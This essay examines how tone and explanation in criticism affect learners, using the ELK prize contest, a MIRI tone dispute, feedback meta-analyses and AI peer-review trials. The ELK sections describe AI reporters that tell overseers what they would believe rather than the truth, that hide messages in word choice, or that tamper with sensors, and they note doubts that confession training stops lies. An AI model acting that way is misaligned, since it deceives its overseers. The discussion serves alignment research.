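Others deny that harshness helps. *Lack of Social Grace Is a Lack of Skill*, a November 2025 reply to Davis, describes asking someone why they cared about something as boring as horses. The writer concluded that the rudeness hadn't produced more information or more honesty. A commenter under Davis's essay said people can be quite blunt and still make others feel listened to.

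In the discussion of the 2025 reply, two people compared ways to warn a driver. They agreed that "Hey moron there's a car coming" is worse than "There's a car coming", and one added that both are worse than shouting "CAR". The insult makes the warning longer without adding information. The shout is abrupt, but it gives the reason, and the driver can look up and see the rest.

### A contest judged by counterexample

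The Alignment Research Center's early 2022 contest is a useful test because the judges were almost always civil but explained some of their verdicts much more fully than others. The contest was about eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of training a reporter to pass on what an AI knows. In the center's example, a person watches a video of a diamond in a vault. The center calls an honest reporter a "direct translator", and one that says what the person watching the video would believe a "human simulator".

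The Alignment Research Center listed nine features of situations that had defeated earlier proposals. A failed proposal could still win at least $5,000 if the judges needed a new counterexample to defeat it. If several people submitted a similar idea, the judges could publish it with a counterexample that later entrants had to address. According to *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, the contest existed mostly to find people the center might hire. This gave the judges a reason to keep counterexamples secret and see who could find them unaided, but they published them anyway.

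The Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports 30 proposals from 25 people and $70,000 in awards. The center's *ELK prize results* reports that the judges had received 197 proposals by the end and awarded $274,000 in 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000 each. About one proposal in six won a prize, and none won the $50,000 maximum. The judges sorted about 90% of the entries into families and published counterexamples to each family, so most people who won nothing could still find out what was wrong with their idea.

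Sam Marks won a prize for proposing to penalize a reporter whose answers jump when the AI's internal state has barely changed. In his example, a thief puts a fake picture in front of the camera, a little faster each time. Once the picture goes up between two frames of the video, a human simulator suddenly changes its answer from "the diamond is gone" to "the diamond is safe", while a direct translator says "gone" every time. The judges objected that the AI might store its knowledge as something like sentences, where adding the word "not" is a tiny change that reverses the meaning. An honest reporter's answers would then jump too.

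That objection fits in two sentences, and Marks can learn from it what a better version would have to handle. "This fails" would also have been true of the proposal, but it was just as true of the entries that won nothing, so it would not have shown Marks what to fix.

Another popular idea was to reward the reporter when its answers help a second AI with some task. The Alignment Research Center credited 18 people with prize-winning versions. The simplest versions earned at most an honorable mention, because the reporter can hide messages for the second AI in its choice of words. The versions that won prizes limited the possible wordings and required the answers to be consistent with one another. To defeat those, the judges had to suppose that the reporter could hide its message in details that nothing else depends on, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. The entries overlapped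 more than the judges had expected, which let them answer many people with one explanation.

The judges admitted that they had made "many fuzzy judgment calls", applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest, and had no time to correct mistakes. They warned that missing out on a prize was not a consistent sign of a proposal's value. An entrant who doubted a decision could still check the counterexample.

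### A contestant argues back

The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* answers several early ideas. One of them is to ask the AI about sensors that nobody has built:

1. The builder installs randomly chosen sensors during training and trains a model to predict a sensor's reading from its description. People can then ask what many other sensors would have shown, and look for signs of tampering.
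2. The breaker objects that the model has only ever practised on sensors that exist. Given a description of one that doesn't, it may conclude that something funny is going on, instead of working out what the sensor would have shown.
3. The breaker adds that some tampering might fool every sensor. Tiny machines could replace everything in the room with copies, and if someone cracked an egg they could fake the sound and produce a yolk. More realistically, the AI could find and tamper with any sensor that people installed, so the correct prediction for an imaginary sensor would be a false reading.

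The post claims only that these failures are possible, without estimating how likely they are.

A contestant who had been on LessWrong for about a month and had just received an award disputed both objections. A separate AI could deal with the imaginary sensors by writing instructions for building each one, and the model would predict what happens if someone follows them. Researchers could test the designs beforehand. The contestant also thought that some small sensor would detect the tiny machines before they were all active, and said anyone who disagreed should name a specific bad event that no small combination of sensors could reveal.

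The first answer seems reasonable, but it makes the other objection more important, because an AI could also tamper with a sensor built from the instructions. In its results post, the Alignment Research Center said it was mainly interested in cases where nobody can prevent tampering. So the two sides disagreed partly about which cases were worth studying, and the contestant could see this because the judges had described the cases that interested them. The contestant also said that the award was an incentive to try harder, so the money may partly explain why the reply was so detailed.

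### Polite replies that explained too little

People could also send in a rough outline before entering. If the judges had time, they would reply with something like "This definitely doesn't qualify" or "This might qualify but would need to be clearer and address issue X". Only the second reply gives the author something to work on.

One entrant sent two outlines and learned only that the existing counterexamples were meant to cover them. The first proposed rewarding an AI for inner workings that researchers can easily study, so that it doesn't come to think in concepts nobody understands. The second required the AI to keep building a much smaller AI to do the same job, in the hope that a human simulator would be hard to shrink. The entrant couldn't tell which counterexamples applied, and posted both outlines so that the judges could explain.

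Ajeya Cotra, a co-author of the original report on the problem, tentatively answered that an AI free to use any concepts may make better predictions, so developers who insisted on human concepts would fall behind those who didn't. The entrant asked why this wouldn't rule out every proposal, since they all cost something. Mark Xu, another co-author, explained that training the reporter might cost only a tenth as much as training the main AI, which makes the predictions. Doubling the cost of the reporter would therefore matter little, but restricting the main AI could be very expensive. Christiano pointed out a different flaw, that the AI might develop parts that look interesting to researchers but play no role in how it works.

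Cotra, who co-wrote the problem, wasn't sure what was wrong with the second outline. If she couldn't immediately match it to a counterexample, the entrant had little chance of doing so. Pointing learners to a list of counterexamples therefore helps only if they can find the one that applies. But the entrant did get an explanation of the first outline by asking, and nothing in the judges' manner made asking difficult.

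The judges sent another entrant short comments on the part of the submission about what it was like to work on the problem, but none on the approach itself, and they didn't answer a follow-up message. The entrant then posted the whole submission on LessWrong, asked whether it was "Not Even Wrong", and said the answer might affect their interest in contributing to AI safety. One commenter replied that the entrant shouldn't take the judges' response as a signal of anything, and compared the entrant to people who don't get a job and decide they were terrible candidates. The entrant found this helpful, and added that the judges had handled hundreds of submissions.

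A different commenter warned the entrant to expect "cold blood assassination" of some of the wording. The entrant had described an imaginary AI whose inner workings nobody knew, but the commenter argued that the entrant's own definitions already determined what it had to do. The entrant replied that they could see some of their mistakes and that the commenter had conveyed the feedback well. This learner got more from a blunt commenter than from polite judges who said nothing about the idea. However, the commenter had given a warning first and had called it a leap of faith to assume that the entrant would benefit.

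### When the tone discourages questions

The contest also provides little evidence about the effects of harsh replies, because the judges were civil, though it does show that a kind reply can leave a learner stuck. Some harsh wording suggests that the critic doesn't owe the learner a reason. For example, calling a flaw "obvious" implies that any competent person would already know it, so a learner who asks about it has to admit to a lack of competence.

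One example comes from a recent discussion of "confessions", in which developers train an AI to admit its own misbehavior. A commenter under *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance* dismissed the approach as "simply not a serious alignment proposal" and said its authors hadn't considered "very basic problems" that Christiano and his colleagues had raised in connection with the contest four years earlier. Another commenter said the training would probably work while AIs are bad at predicting which lies they can get away with, but would help much less with far more capable systems.

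Both comments tell readers where to look for a flaw. But the first also tells them they should already have known about it, which makes it harder to ask which problem the commenter means. One reader did argue back, suggesting that the contest's assumptions might not hold for today's language models, but first admitted to having read only a summary of the original report and perhaps having missed something important.

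People hesitate to ask questions even when critics invite them to. The contest page had a section headed "Ask dumb questions!", with a promise that the judges would try to answer every clarifying question. Several people still called their questions stupid, silly or naive. They may only have been echoing the heading, but fewer would probably have asked if the judges had called earlier questions stupid.

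Bohr could argue with Feynman for two hours without risking anything, because he outranked him and had asked for his opinion. A learner who argues with a senior critic does take a risk. A reviewer of Davis's essay also said that people irritated by a critic become hostile to the critic's message. If so, a harsh tone can lead learners to reject a good reason even when the critic states it in full.

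### Turner and Soares

The discussion of Kwa's year at MIRI also produced a dispute about tone. Alex Turner wrote in 2023 that one conversation with Nate Soares had taken away much of his enthusiasm for alignment theory. He said he would have given up a tenth of his cash to erase the conversation and its emotional effects. Turner didn't think Soares could have known how badly he in particular would take it. But he argued that someone who is harsh with many people will predictably hurt a few of them very much.

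One commenter had suspected that people were just sensitive to blunt, confrontational argument in a setting that called for it, but after reading more of the accounts thought there was probably more to it. A former office contractor at MIRI insisted that the problem went beyond bluntness in technical arguments, because the contractor had been afraid of Soares's anger over things like lunch orders. Soares apologized. He said the incidents sounded real but the account lacked some context, and that he had been working on his temper with some success.

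Soares didn't accept that he was breaking the community's norms. He said that people follow different rules of conversation, and that in these disputes each side had violated norms the other considered basic. He said he offered apologies instead of criticisms of his own because he thought that, as the more senior person, he had more responsibility for making a conversation go well. Turner called Soares's claim about norms "preposterous". He said that even simply asking Soares to respond to his claims instead of insulting his reasoning led to a long and painful negotiation, until Turner gave up.

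Even if both sides broke norms equally often, the consequences were unequal. A junior researcher who feels slighted may stop asking for explanations, as Kwa's team did when they held back their disagreements, while a senior researcher can still ask a junior one to explain. Turner says the harshness also took the place of an answer to his claims, so he seems to have faced both a harsh tone and missing reasons. The contractor complained only about anger, which a rule requiring critics to give reasons would not have addressed.

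Some participants thought that brilliance and rudeness often come together, and that it would be a mistake to lose the brilliance by trying to remove the rudeness. Another asked how a social penalty for rudeness would make anyone less insightful, and got no clear answer. Soares said that if he keeps talking while frustrated, people say he is almost yelling, and if he leaves, they say he is storming out. One suggestion was to come back and restart the conversation after calming down. A critic can do this easily in writing by saying that they see a flaw in the proposal and will explain it tomorrow.

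### What each view predicts

Suppose researchers give each learner one of the four kinds of reply to a flawed proposal. Later they give everyone a new proposal with ten flaws and count how many each learner finds. The hypothetical numbers below illustrate different effects tone could have.

| Reply | Tone doesn't affect learning | Harshness stops questions | Harshness makes learners reject reasons |
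|---|---|---|---|
| Civil, with a reason | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Harsh, with a reason | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Civil, without a reason | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Harsh, without a reason | 3 | 1 | 3 |

If harshness stops learners from asking questions, it does the most damage when the critic gives no reason, because the learner then needs to ask for one. If it makes learners reject reasons, it does the most damage when the critic gives one. Both could happen at once. Harsh replies would then score 4 with a reason and 1 without, and a reason would make a difference of three flaws in either tone, as if the effects of tone and reasons were independent. Researchers could separate the two effects by repeating the experiment without letting learners ask questions. If civil replies without a reason work better than harsh ones only because learners can follow them up, their advantage should disappear.

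If Davis is right that politeness makes the message less clear, harsh replies with a reason should do slightly better than civil ones. If Wentworth's approach to mentoring is right, learners who get no reasons should eventually find more flaws than the others, at least when they have exercises and peers to practise with. People who object mainly to verdicts without reasons expect those learners to find fewer.

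The views also differ about who will still be working on alignment a year later. If tone mainly determines whether people stay, learners who get harsh criticism with reasons will improve and then leave, while those who get kind verdicts without reasons will stay and keep making the same mistakes. If people leave because they aren't given reasons and can't see how to improve, kind verdicts without reasons will lose nearly as many people as harsh ones. If harshness matters mostly because it stops people from asking for reasons, harsh verdicts without reasons should lose far more people than any of the other three replies.

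Researchers would need to be careful not to count every departure as a failure. Kwa, for example, thought that certain criticism would have made him leave his project, and he wished he had heard it earlier. Researchers would therefore also need to ask why people left, and whether they gave up on one project or the whole field.

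## What studies find about feedback with and without reasons

Education researchers have run many simpler versions of that experiment on students. A student answers a question on a computer, and the program marks the answer right or wrong, shows the correct answer, or explains why an answer is right or wrong, which is called elaborated feedback. In a classroom, a mark of "wrong" is the closest equivalent to a bare verdict, and elaborated feedback is the closest to a verdict with a reason.

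### Marks, answers and explanations

*Effects of Feedback in a Computer-Based Learning Environment on Students' Learning Outcomes* (Van der Kleij, Feskens and Eggen, 2015) is a meta-analysis that pools the results of 40 such studies. It reports each result as an effect size, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores vary. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, an effect size of 0.5 means that the group with feedback averaged 5 points higher. In the last column of the table, which assumes that scores follow a bell curve, 50% would mean that feedback had no effect.

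| Feedback | Average effect size | Gain on that test | Share of the comparison group that the average student beats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 0.05 | 0.5 points | 52% |
| Correct answer | 0.32 | 3.2 points | 63% |
| Elaborated | 0.49 | 4.9 points | 69% |

Right-or-wrong marks hardly helped, which suggests that verdicts without reasons teach little. The advantage of elaborated feedback was greatest for higher-order learning, where students have to apply ideas instead of remembering them, and research is mostly work of that kind.

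The gap of 0.44 between the top and bottom rows probably overstates how much a reason would help an alignment learner. Elaborated feedback often comes with the correct answer, and a critic of an alignment proposal has no correct answer to give. If most of the explanations in these studies came with the answer, the explaining itself may have added only about 0.17, the difference between the last two rows. Explaining might add more when there is no answer to copy, but we can't tell from these averages. Individual results ranged from −0.78 to 2.29.

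Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie (2020) found a similar pattern in a much larger meta-analysis, *The Power of Feedback Revisited*, which pooled 435 studies with about 61,000 participants. The average effect of feedback was 0.48. Rewards and punishments, which contain very little information, had an effect of 0.24, compared with 0.46 for corrective feedback and 0.99 for what they call high-information feedback. They conclude that feedback works better the more information it contains.

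Their categories only roughly match the distinction between verdicts and reasons. "Corrective" feedback covers right-or-wrong marks, correct answers and some advice on how to do the task better. "High-information" feedback does all this and also helps students monitor their own attention, emotions or motivation. So the 0.99 is for feedback closer to good coaching than to a one-sentence objection, and it comes from only 42 results. Studies in different categories may also differ in ways unrelated to feedback.

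The averages also appear to be too high. Journal articles reported an average effect of 0.49 and dissertations 0.36, probably because disappointing results are harder to publish. The overall average was 0.55 before Wisniewski and colleagues removed 35 extreme values. Some of those values came from an earlier analysis of music as a reward for students, which listed two effects larger than 10, equivalent to gains of more than 100 points on the test described above.

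A smaller finding bears on whether learners stay in a field. In 21% of the results for motivation, feedback left people less motivated or less confident. In 86% of those cases, the feedback was a reward or punishment with little information in it. A bare verdict isn't quite a punishment, but it contains just as little information.

### When feedback lowers performance

The best-known evidence that feedback can do harm comes from Kluger and DeNisi (1996), in *The effects of feedback interventions on performance*. They collected 607 comparisons between people who got feedback on a task and people who didn't, with 23,663 observations in all. Feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations on average, but lowered it in more than a third of the comparisons. Chance didn't explain this, and neither did whether the feedback was positive or negative, since both kinds had similar effects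 on average. So a rejection isn't harmful just because it is negative. In a later meta-analysis by Wisniewski and colleagues, which covered only education, 17% of the effects were negative.

Kluger and DeNisi (1998), in *Feedback Interventions*, attribute the harm to where feedback directs people's attention. People compare feedback with a goal and try to close any gap they notice, but they can only attend to a few gaps at once. Feedback that makes them think about the task leads them to work on it, while feedback that makes them think about themselves leaves less attention for the work, and their feelings may interfere. Both praise and destructive criticism had weaker effects than feedback that kept people's attention off themselves. Feedback worked better when people also had a clear goal.

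Kluger and DeNisi's theory offers a plausible account of how leaving out the reason could do damage. "You're assuming that people can tell a correct criticism from a persuasive one" directs the learner to a part of the proposal, whereas a learner who hears only "This fails" has no particular part to examine and may start wondering whether they are any good at alignment research. This is an inference from the theory, which Kluger and DeNisi describe as preliminary.

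Kluger and DeNisi's review also complicates the case for asking critics to explain more. An old theory held that more specific feedback helps more, but they say the evidence for it is inconsistent. A revised theory, that moderately specific feedback works best, was no better supported. Specific feedback doesn't always explain, since a student can get a separate mark for every line of a proof without learning why any line is wrong. Still, the review gives reason not to assume that a longer, more detailed reply is necessarily more useful.

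They also found that feedback helps less when a task is complex or unfamiliar, so the people who need it most, such as newcomers to alignment research, tend to gain the least.

Kluger and DeNisi criticize an influential 1956 review for treating people's liking for feedback as evidence that it improves their work. The same caution applies to alignment researchers' testimony. Kwa and Shimi can show that they wanted reasons, and in some cases what problems the lack of them caused, but a learner can badly want an explanation and still learn little from it.

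### Learning from being wrong

People may not learn from being told "wrong", even when it gives them all the information they need. *Not Learning From Failure* (Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach, 2019) reports five studies with 1,674 participants, who answered questions with only two possible answers and then found out whether they were right. Both kinds of feedback revealed the correct answer, because someone who picked A and heard "wrong" could work out that the answer was B. On a later test, participants still did worse on what they had learned from "wrong" than on what they had learned from "right". The effect appeared with professional, linguistic and social material. Eskreis-Winkler's *Oops!* describes one version in which more than 300 telemarketers answered ten questions about customer service.

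*You think failure is hard*, a later review by Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach, gives two explanations. Failure threatens people's view of themselves, so they stop paying attention. Learning from failure also takes more thought, because the learner has to work out what is true from hearing what isn't.

*A Tendency to Answer Consistently Can Generate Apparent Failures to Learn From Failure*, a commentary on the 2019 paper, argues that the main task's scoring could produce this result even if people learned equally well from both kinds of feedback. Some people learn nothing and repeat their first answer, which earns a point if they were told "right" but not if they were told "wrong".

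Suppose there are 100 people in each group, and half of each group learn the correct answer from the feedback. Of the other 50 in each group, 40 repeat their first answer and 10 switch. In the group that heard "right", 50 + 40 = 90 people get the question right on the test. In the group that heard "wrong", 50 + 10 = 60 do. The groups learned the same amount, but their scores differ by 30 points.

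The commentary also reports an experiment in which participants got no feedback. The gap still appeared when the scoring treated some of them as having succeeded and others as having failed. People may still learn less from failure than from success, but this task can't show that unless researchers rule out the habit of repeating answers. The same doubt applies to any other version that scores repeated answers this way.

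*Learning from Failure Is Like Learning from Unsolicited Advice*, a more recent article, argues that people learn less from failure than from success, whether the failure carries more, less or the same amount of information. It is hard to judge how strong the evidence for this is without knowing how many of the supporting studies share the scoring problem.

For bare verdicts, the number of possible answers matters more than the dispute over the 2019 result. On a two-choice quiz, "wrong" reveals the right answer, whereas "this fails" leaves many possible flaws in a proposal. If the 2019 result is right, learners have trouble using even the quiz feedback, and a critic who adds a reason can't be sure the learner is still listening. Even if the result is an artefact of the scoring, "this fails" is still much harder to use than "wrong" on the quiz.

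### Finding one's own mistakes

People who defend leaving reasons out could fairly object that the classroom studies don't test their idea. A student who sees "wrong" on a quiz often just moves on to the next question, but Wentworth wants learners to look for the flaw. The effect of 0.05 for right-or-wrong marks may greatly understate what someone gains from a five-hour search.

One experiment gives some support to the defence of blunt criticism. In *Effects of feedback in a computer-based assessment for learning*, Van der Kleij, Eggen and colleagues (2012) randomly divided students at a Dutch higher education institute into three groups. One group got the correct answers with explanations immediately, another got the same after a delay, and the third got only right-or-wrong marks after a delay. The groups' scores on the final test did not differ significantly.

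Students who got explanations didn't do detectably better than those who got only marks. The experiment could have missed a real difference, particularly a moderate one, but nothing in the result suggests that students who got only marks did better. Withholding explanations would be justified only if those students did better, or if the critic's time were very valuable.

A mentor who gives the learner a week to search for the flaw before explaining it is using a milder form of withholding. In their 2015 meta-analysis, van der Kleij, Feskens and Eggen found that delayed feedback had smaller effects on average than immediate feedback. Immediate feedback seemed to work better for simple learning and delayed feedback for more complex learning, which would support the mentor's delay, but the pattern wasn't statistically significant. In a computer test, delayed feedback may also just mean that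 the student sees it at the end, with no chance to search for mistakes first.

Better evidence supports letting learners try something and fail before anyone teaches them. According to *Learning from Failure Is Like Learning from Unsolicited Advice*, people learn more from failure than from instruction alone, especially if they are confident they can learn. It suggests that people start with a deliberately silly answer, so that the first mistake doesn't hurt, and advise someone else after they fail.

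This fits the exercises in Wentworth's training programme rather well. Wisniewski and colleagues also found a large average effect, 0.85, for feedback that students gave each other, compared with 0.47 for feedback from teachers. The 0.85 figure comes from only eight studies, and they advise caution about it. Even if it holds, it supports having peers give reasons, not leaving learners without them.

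In a footnote, Kluger and DeNisi also mention research in which feedback harmed the learning of motor skills and judgement tasks. A defender of silence could say that these learners came to rely on the feedback and never learned to notice their own errors, as a newcomer might come to rely on a mentor's objections. If so, mentors should give feedback less often or let learners check their own work before hearing from others. Replacing each explanation with a bare verdict wouldn't help, because the learner would still rely on the mentor to judge the work.

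Explanations can also go beyond the flaw in the current proposal. In the 2020 meta-analysis, the high-information category, which included help with managing one's own learning, had the largest effect of the three. A critic who worries that learners will fix one flaw and miss the general lesson could explain how they found it. Saying "I looked for the step where you rely on a human to notice something" gives the learner a way to check the next proposal.

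### From quizzes to research

The person who writes a quiz explanation knows the right answer, but an alignment critic may be wrong about the flaw, or may name a small one and miss the one that matters. Even reviewers who read a whole paper miss a lot. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, cite an experiment at a major machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that researchers had planted. A human critic's explanation is therefore likely to teach less, on average, than a textbook's. A bare verdict has the same weakness and is harder to check.

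Students also usually take their final test on the material they have just practised, while an alignment learner needs to do better on a different proposal, perhaps months later. The stronger results for higher-order learning are encouraging. So is the 2015 meta-analysis's finding that effects were smaller in primary and high schools, since most people who propose alignment ideas are adults. But Kluger and DeNisi's results suggest smaller gains on hard and unfamiliar tasks. Many of the studies are also old, and half of the effects in the 2020 meta-analysis come from work published in 1985 or earlier.

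The direction of the classroom evidence probably carries over to research, because knowing what is wrong with an answer should help with any task the learner will attempt again. The effects probably won't be the same size, so we shouldn't expect an alignment learner who gets reasons to beat 69% of those who don't.

### Asking reviewers to be specific

Peer review at AI conferences is a closer comparison because there is no answer key, reviewers are short of time, and authors complain about two-word objections such as "not novel". In late 2024, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the largest in machine learning, tested an AI system that prompted reviewers to explain their comments.

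*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which about half of 44,831 reviews were randomly selected for feedback from an LLM system. An hour after a reviewer submitted a selected review, the system privately sent them suggestions, mostly about comments that were too vague for the paper's authors to act on. It also flagged misunderstandings and unprofessional remarks, but it didn't offer new criticisms of the paper. Reviewers could ignore the feedback. Each review took the system about a minute and cost about 50 cents.

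One reviewer had written that three theorems depended on a strong assumption. When the system prompted the reviewer to explain why this was a problem here, the reviewer pointed to earlier papers that hadn't needed the assumption, and asked the authors to discuss what happens when it doesn't hold or what makes it hard to remove. The authors could look up those papers and answer. Another reviewer, who had complained that a method covered too few visual tasks, just pasted in the system's suggested question.

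Reviewers revised 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received suggestions. In the control group, reviewers revised 9.4% without prompting. The other main results compare everyone selected for suggestions, including people who ignored them, with everyone who wasn't selected.

| Outcome | No suggestions | Selected for suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Words added to the review | 7 | 21 |
| Length of the authors' reply | 807 words | 855 words |
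| Length of the reviewer's answer to that reply | 110 words | 116 words |
| Papers accepted | 30.8% | 32.3% |

The increases in length were statistically significant, but the difference in acceptance was not. For acceptance, the second column covers papers with at least one selected review. Reviewers who revised after getting suggestions added 80 words on average. Two AI researchers, who didn't know which version was which, preferred the revised review in 89 of 100 pairs. Thakkar and colleagues drew those pairs from reviews whose writers had adopted most of the suggestions, so the result shows that following the advice improves a review, but it doesn't show that the typical review in the trial got much better.

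The authors' replies grew by 48 words while the reviews grew by only 14 more than in the control group. This resembles the imbalance Habryka complained about, but here the extra work seems healthy because the comments had become easier to answer. However, the trial measured how much authors wrote, not what they learned, and an annoyed author can also write a long reply.

The lack of a clear effect on acceptance isn't surprising, because a clear objection may help authors fix a paper or help the committee see why it should reject the paper. Zou and Thakkar, in *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality*, say the result fits their aim of improving the discussion rather than arguing for or against papers.

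Almost three quarters of the reviewers left their reviews unchanged, even though they had already read the paper and the system had pointed out which comments were vague and what was missing. This may be the most discouraging result for forums, since a forum that only reminds critics to give reasons should expect most of them to carry on as before. Lack of time may partly explain why so few reviewers revised, as those who submitted well before the deadline were more likely to do so.

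Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, asked 51 of the ICLR reviewers about the feedback. Forty said they had meant to revise their reviews, and 29 said they did. That is a much higher share than in the trial, so the survey must have attracted unusually willing reviewers. Of the 19 who described their changes, nine had added explanations or examples, and others had made their wording clearer or their requests more concrete. One reported changing some language but no decisions. Some who left their reviews alone found the suggestions useless or redundant, and one blamed laziness.

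More experienced reviewers were less likely to revise their comments, perhaps because the comments needed less work. If the reviewers were instead less willing to change them, that would be unfortunate for learners, because experienced reviewers' reasons are the most useful.

### Longer reviews

In a second large trial, at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2026, Kim and colleagues randomly assigned some reviewers to a policy that banned AI tools and others to one that allowed them for understanding papers and polishing text, but not for judging the work. Reviews under the looser policy were 5.5% to 7% longer. The senior researchers overseeing the process rated them slightly better, by 0.08 on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5, and the extra length explained part of that difference. The policies had almost no effect on which papers were accepted. The groups' actual AI use differed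 less than the policies required, since 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban who answered an anonymous survey admitted to using AI.

These gains in length are a poor measure of how much reviews explain. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists examined reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. One fault they found in AI reviewers was burying a good objection in too much text. In one case, an AI reviewer wrote six paragraphs on the biological effects of a very powerful MRI scanner. Its useful point was that a small, short study couldn't show the scanner to be safe, and it could have said this and asked for a softer claim in a tenth of the space. A learner who gets a review like this has a reason, but may still have to search for it.

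In 2026, ICML offered authors AI feedback on their papers before submission. The organizers report that it helped authors fix gaps in their theory and run new experiments, though this isn't based on a controlled comparison. A learner who gets a verdict without reasons could use such a tool to list possible flaws in minutes. That would considerably shorten the search for what was wrong, but the learner still couldn't tell whether the critic's objection was on the list.

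## What studies find about harsh tone

Most of the experiments on students varied how much a reply explained. To measure the effect of harshness, researchers would have to vary the tone and keep the explanation the same. Few experiments do this, and the best-known research on harsh criticism varied both together.

### Baron's destructive criticism

In *Negative effects of destructive criticism* (1988), the psychologist Robert Baron gave 83 undergraduates either constructive or destructive criticism of their work. Those who got destructive criticism reported more anger and tension, and expected to resist the critic more in future disagreements. In another experiment, with 106 undergraduates, destructive criticism of one task led people to set lower goals and feel less capable on two later tasks than constructive criticism or no feedback did. Baron also asked 108 employees of a food-processing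 company to rate 14 possible causes of conflict at work, and they rated poor use of criticism above competition over resources.

In the destructive criticism quoted in *Subtly offending feedback* (Krings, Jacobshagen and colleagues, 2015), the critic wasn't impressed, thought "the whole thing needs to be fixed", and suggested that the student hadn't tried or had no talent. The critic was rude, but also blamed the student and didn't name anything wrong with the work. The constructive criticism was considerate and specific, and didn't blame the student.

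Baron's two kinds of criticism differed in harshness, in vagueness and in whether they blamed a lack of talent. Any one of these differences could have caused the whole drop in his students' confidence. Testing every combination would take eight groups, and Baron compared only two. "This is hopeless" is harsh and vague, but it doesn't accuse the learner of lacking talent, so it may do less damage than the criticism Baron's students received.

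### Blame without rudeness, and offence without either

Krings and colleagues describe two later experiments that separated blame from rudeness. Hareli and Hess (2008) asked people to imagine someone explaining their poor result in various ways, none harshly worded. The explanations that hurt most pointed to something permanent about the person. Raver and colleagues (2012) used harsh words without explicit blame. Participants who imagined being told that their presentation was ineffective and careless, and then overhearing the critic call it uniquely useless, were angry and trusted the critic less.

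These experiments show that harsh words and explicit blame can each hurt without the other. They don't settle what effect leaving out the reasons for a criticism has, because Raver's critic was both harsh and vague, calling the analysis incomplete without mentioning what was missing.

Krings and colleagues went on to test whether friendly criticism with reasons could also offend. They showed 132 students a film in which a professor gave feedback to another student. In some versions the professor stayed polite but made small mistakes seem serious, in one of three ways:

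- The professor went on and on about why something was a mistake, such as pasting a statistics program's raw tables into a course paper.
- The professor exaggerated the importance of a trivial error, such as a misplaced dot in the references.
- The professor said that the student could easily have avoided the problem.

Students judged these versions less fair than constructive criticism but fairer than openly destructive criticism. Experiments on supervisors have found that people accept criticism more readily from someone who treats them fairly, so a polite critic who seems unfair may still fail to persuade them, even with a good reason.

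The last version resembles calling a flaw "obvious" on an alignment forum. Critics who try to help by explaining a flaw at great length may come across like the long-winded version, since a learner who reads six paragraphs about one mistake may conclude that the critic thinks they are stupid. But the students who judged the fairness of these versions were onlookers with nothing of their own at stake.

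### Motivation

Fong, Patall and colleagues (2018) pooled 78 studies in *A Meta-Analysis of Negative Feedback on Intrinsic Motivation*. Intrinsic motivation is the wish to do something because it is interesting or enjoyable. Researchers measure it by asking people how much they liked a task, or by watching how long they continue when free to stop.

On average, people who were told they had done badly were about as motivated as people who got neutral feedback or none, and 0.37 standard deviations less motivated than people who got praise. Negative feedback therefore doesn't seem to put most people off a task. This is less certain than the average suggests, because in the three studies that measured motivation both before and after, it fell by about 0.4 standard deviations following negative feedback and didn't change significantly without it.

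In *Effects of feedback sign and credibility on goal setting and task performance*, people who got negative feedback outperformed people who got positive feedback, and they set higher goals when the negative feedback was more credible. Baron's students set lower goals after destructive criticism, so how a critic delivers negative feedback probably matters more than the fact that it is negative.

Some studies compared two kinds of negative feedback directly, which makes them the most useful here. A positive number in the table means people who got the kind named first were more motivated.

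| Comparison | Number of comparisons | Difference in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| With or without instructions for improving | 7 | 0.86 | 0.66 to 1.07 |
| With or without a statement of high expectations and confidence | 4 | 0.44 | 0.03 to 0.84 |
| Non-controlling or controlling language | 3 | 0.39 | 0.12 to 0.66 |
| Non-threatening or threatening | 6 | 0.24 | −0.01 to 0.47 |

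The instructions made the largest difference, while softening the threat made no statistically significant difference. This is some of the best evidence that missing content harms motivation more than harsh wording does, but it rests on only a handful of comparisons, and the top and bottom rows of the table mostly come from different experiments. The intervals in the table are also valid only if every study measured the same underlying effect. When Fong and colleagues let the effect vary between studies, the intervals widened to 0.33 to 1.58 for instructions and −0.21 to 0.85 for threat. These overlap, so the true effects could be similar.

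The wording in the experiments also matters. In one example, some people searching for words in a puzzle heard that looking along upward diagonals was a useful strategy, while others heard only how many words they had found and that this wasn't very good. A critic of an alignment proposal can often name a flaw but seldom has a strategy like that to offer, so naming the flaw may do less for motivation than 0.86 suggests. Researchers have sometimes defined instructional feedback as specific directions given in a non-confrontational way, so some of the benefit in the first row could come from tone.

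In one of the threat comparisons, both groups heard that their score was among the lowest the experimenter had seen. The milder version added that the person might be tired or overworked, which could affect the test. So the milder critic gave an excuse as well as a gentler message, and neither critic explained what the person had done wrong.

Fong and colleagues also compared feedback with and without instructions across different studies. Negative feedback with instructions raised motivation by 0.30 standard deviations relative to neutral or no feedback, while negative feedback without instructions had practically no effect. This advantage disappeared when they allowed for real differences between the studies. The direct comparisons deserve more weight, because in those the same researchers gave both kinds of feedback to similar people doing the same task.

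### Wise feedback

The second row of the table covers what psychologists call wise feedback, in which critics say they have high standards and believe the student can meet them. The example is from an experiment by David Yeager and colleagues (2014). Some students got a note saying that their teacher had commented on their paper because the teacher had very high expectations and knew they could reach them. Other students got a note saying only that the comments were there to give them feedback.

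This is closer to a test of tone than Baron's experiments were, because the students without the encouraging note still got comments on their work. The average benefit of 0.44 suggests that how a critic presents a reason matters even when the learner gets the reason either way. With only four comparisons, though, the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to about twice that size. The benefit also came from adding encouragement to ordinary criticism, so it doesn't show how much harm an insult would do.

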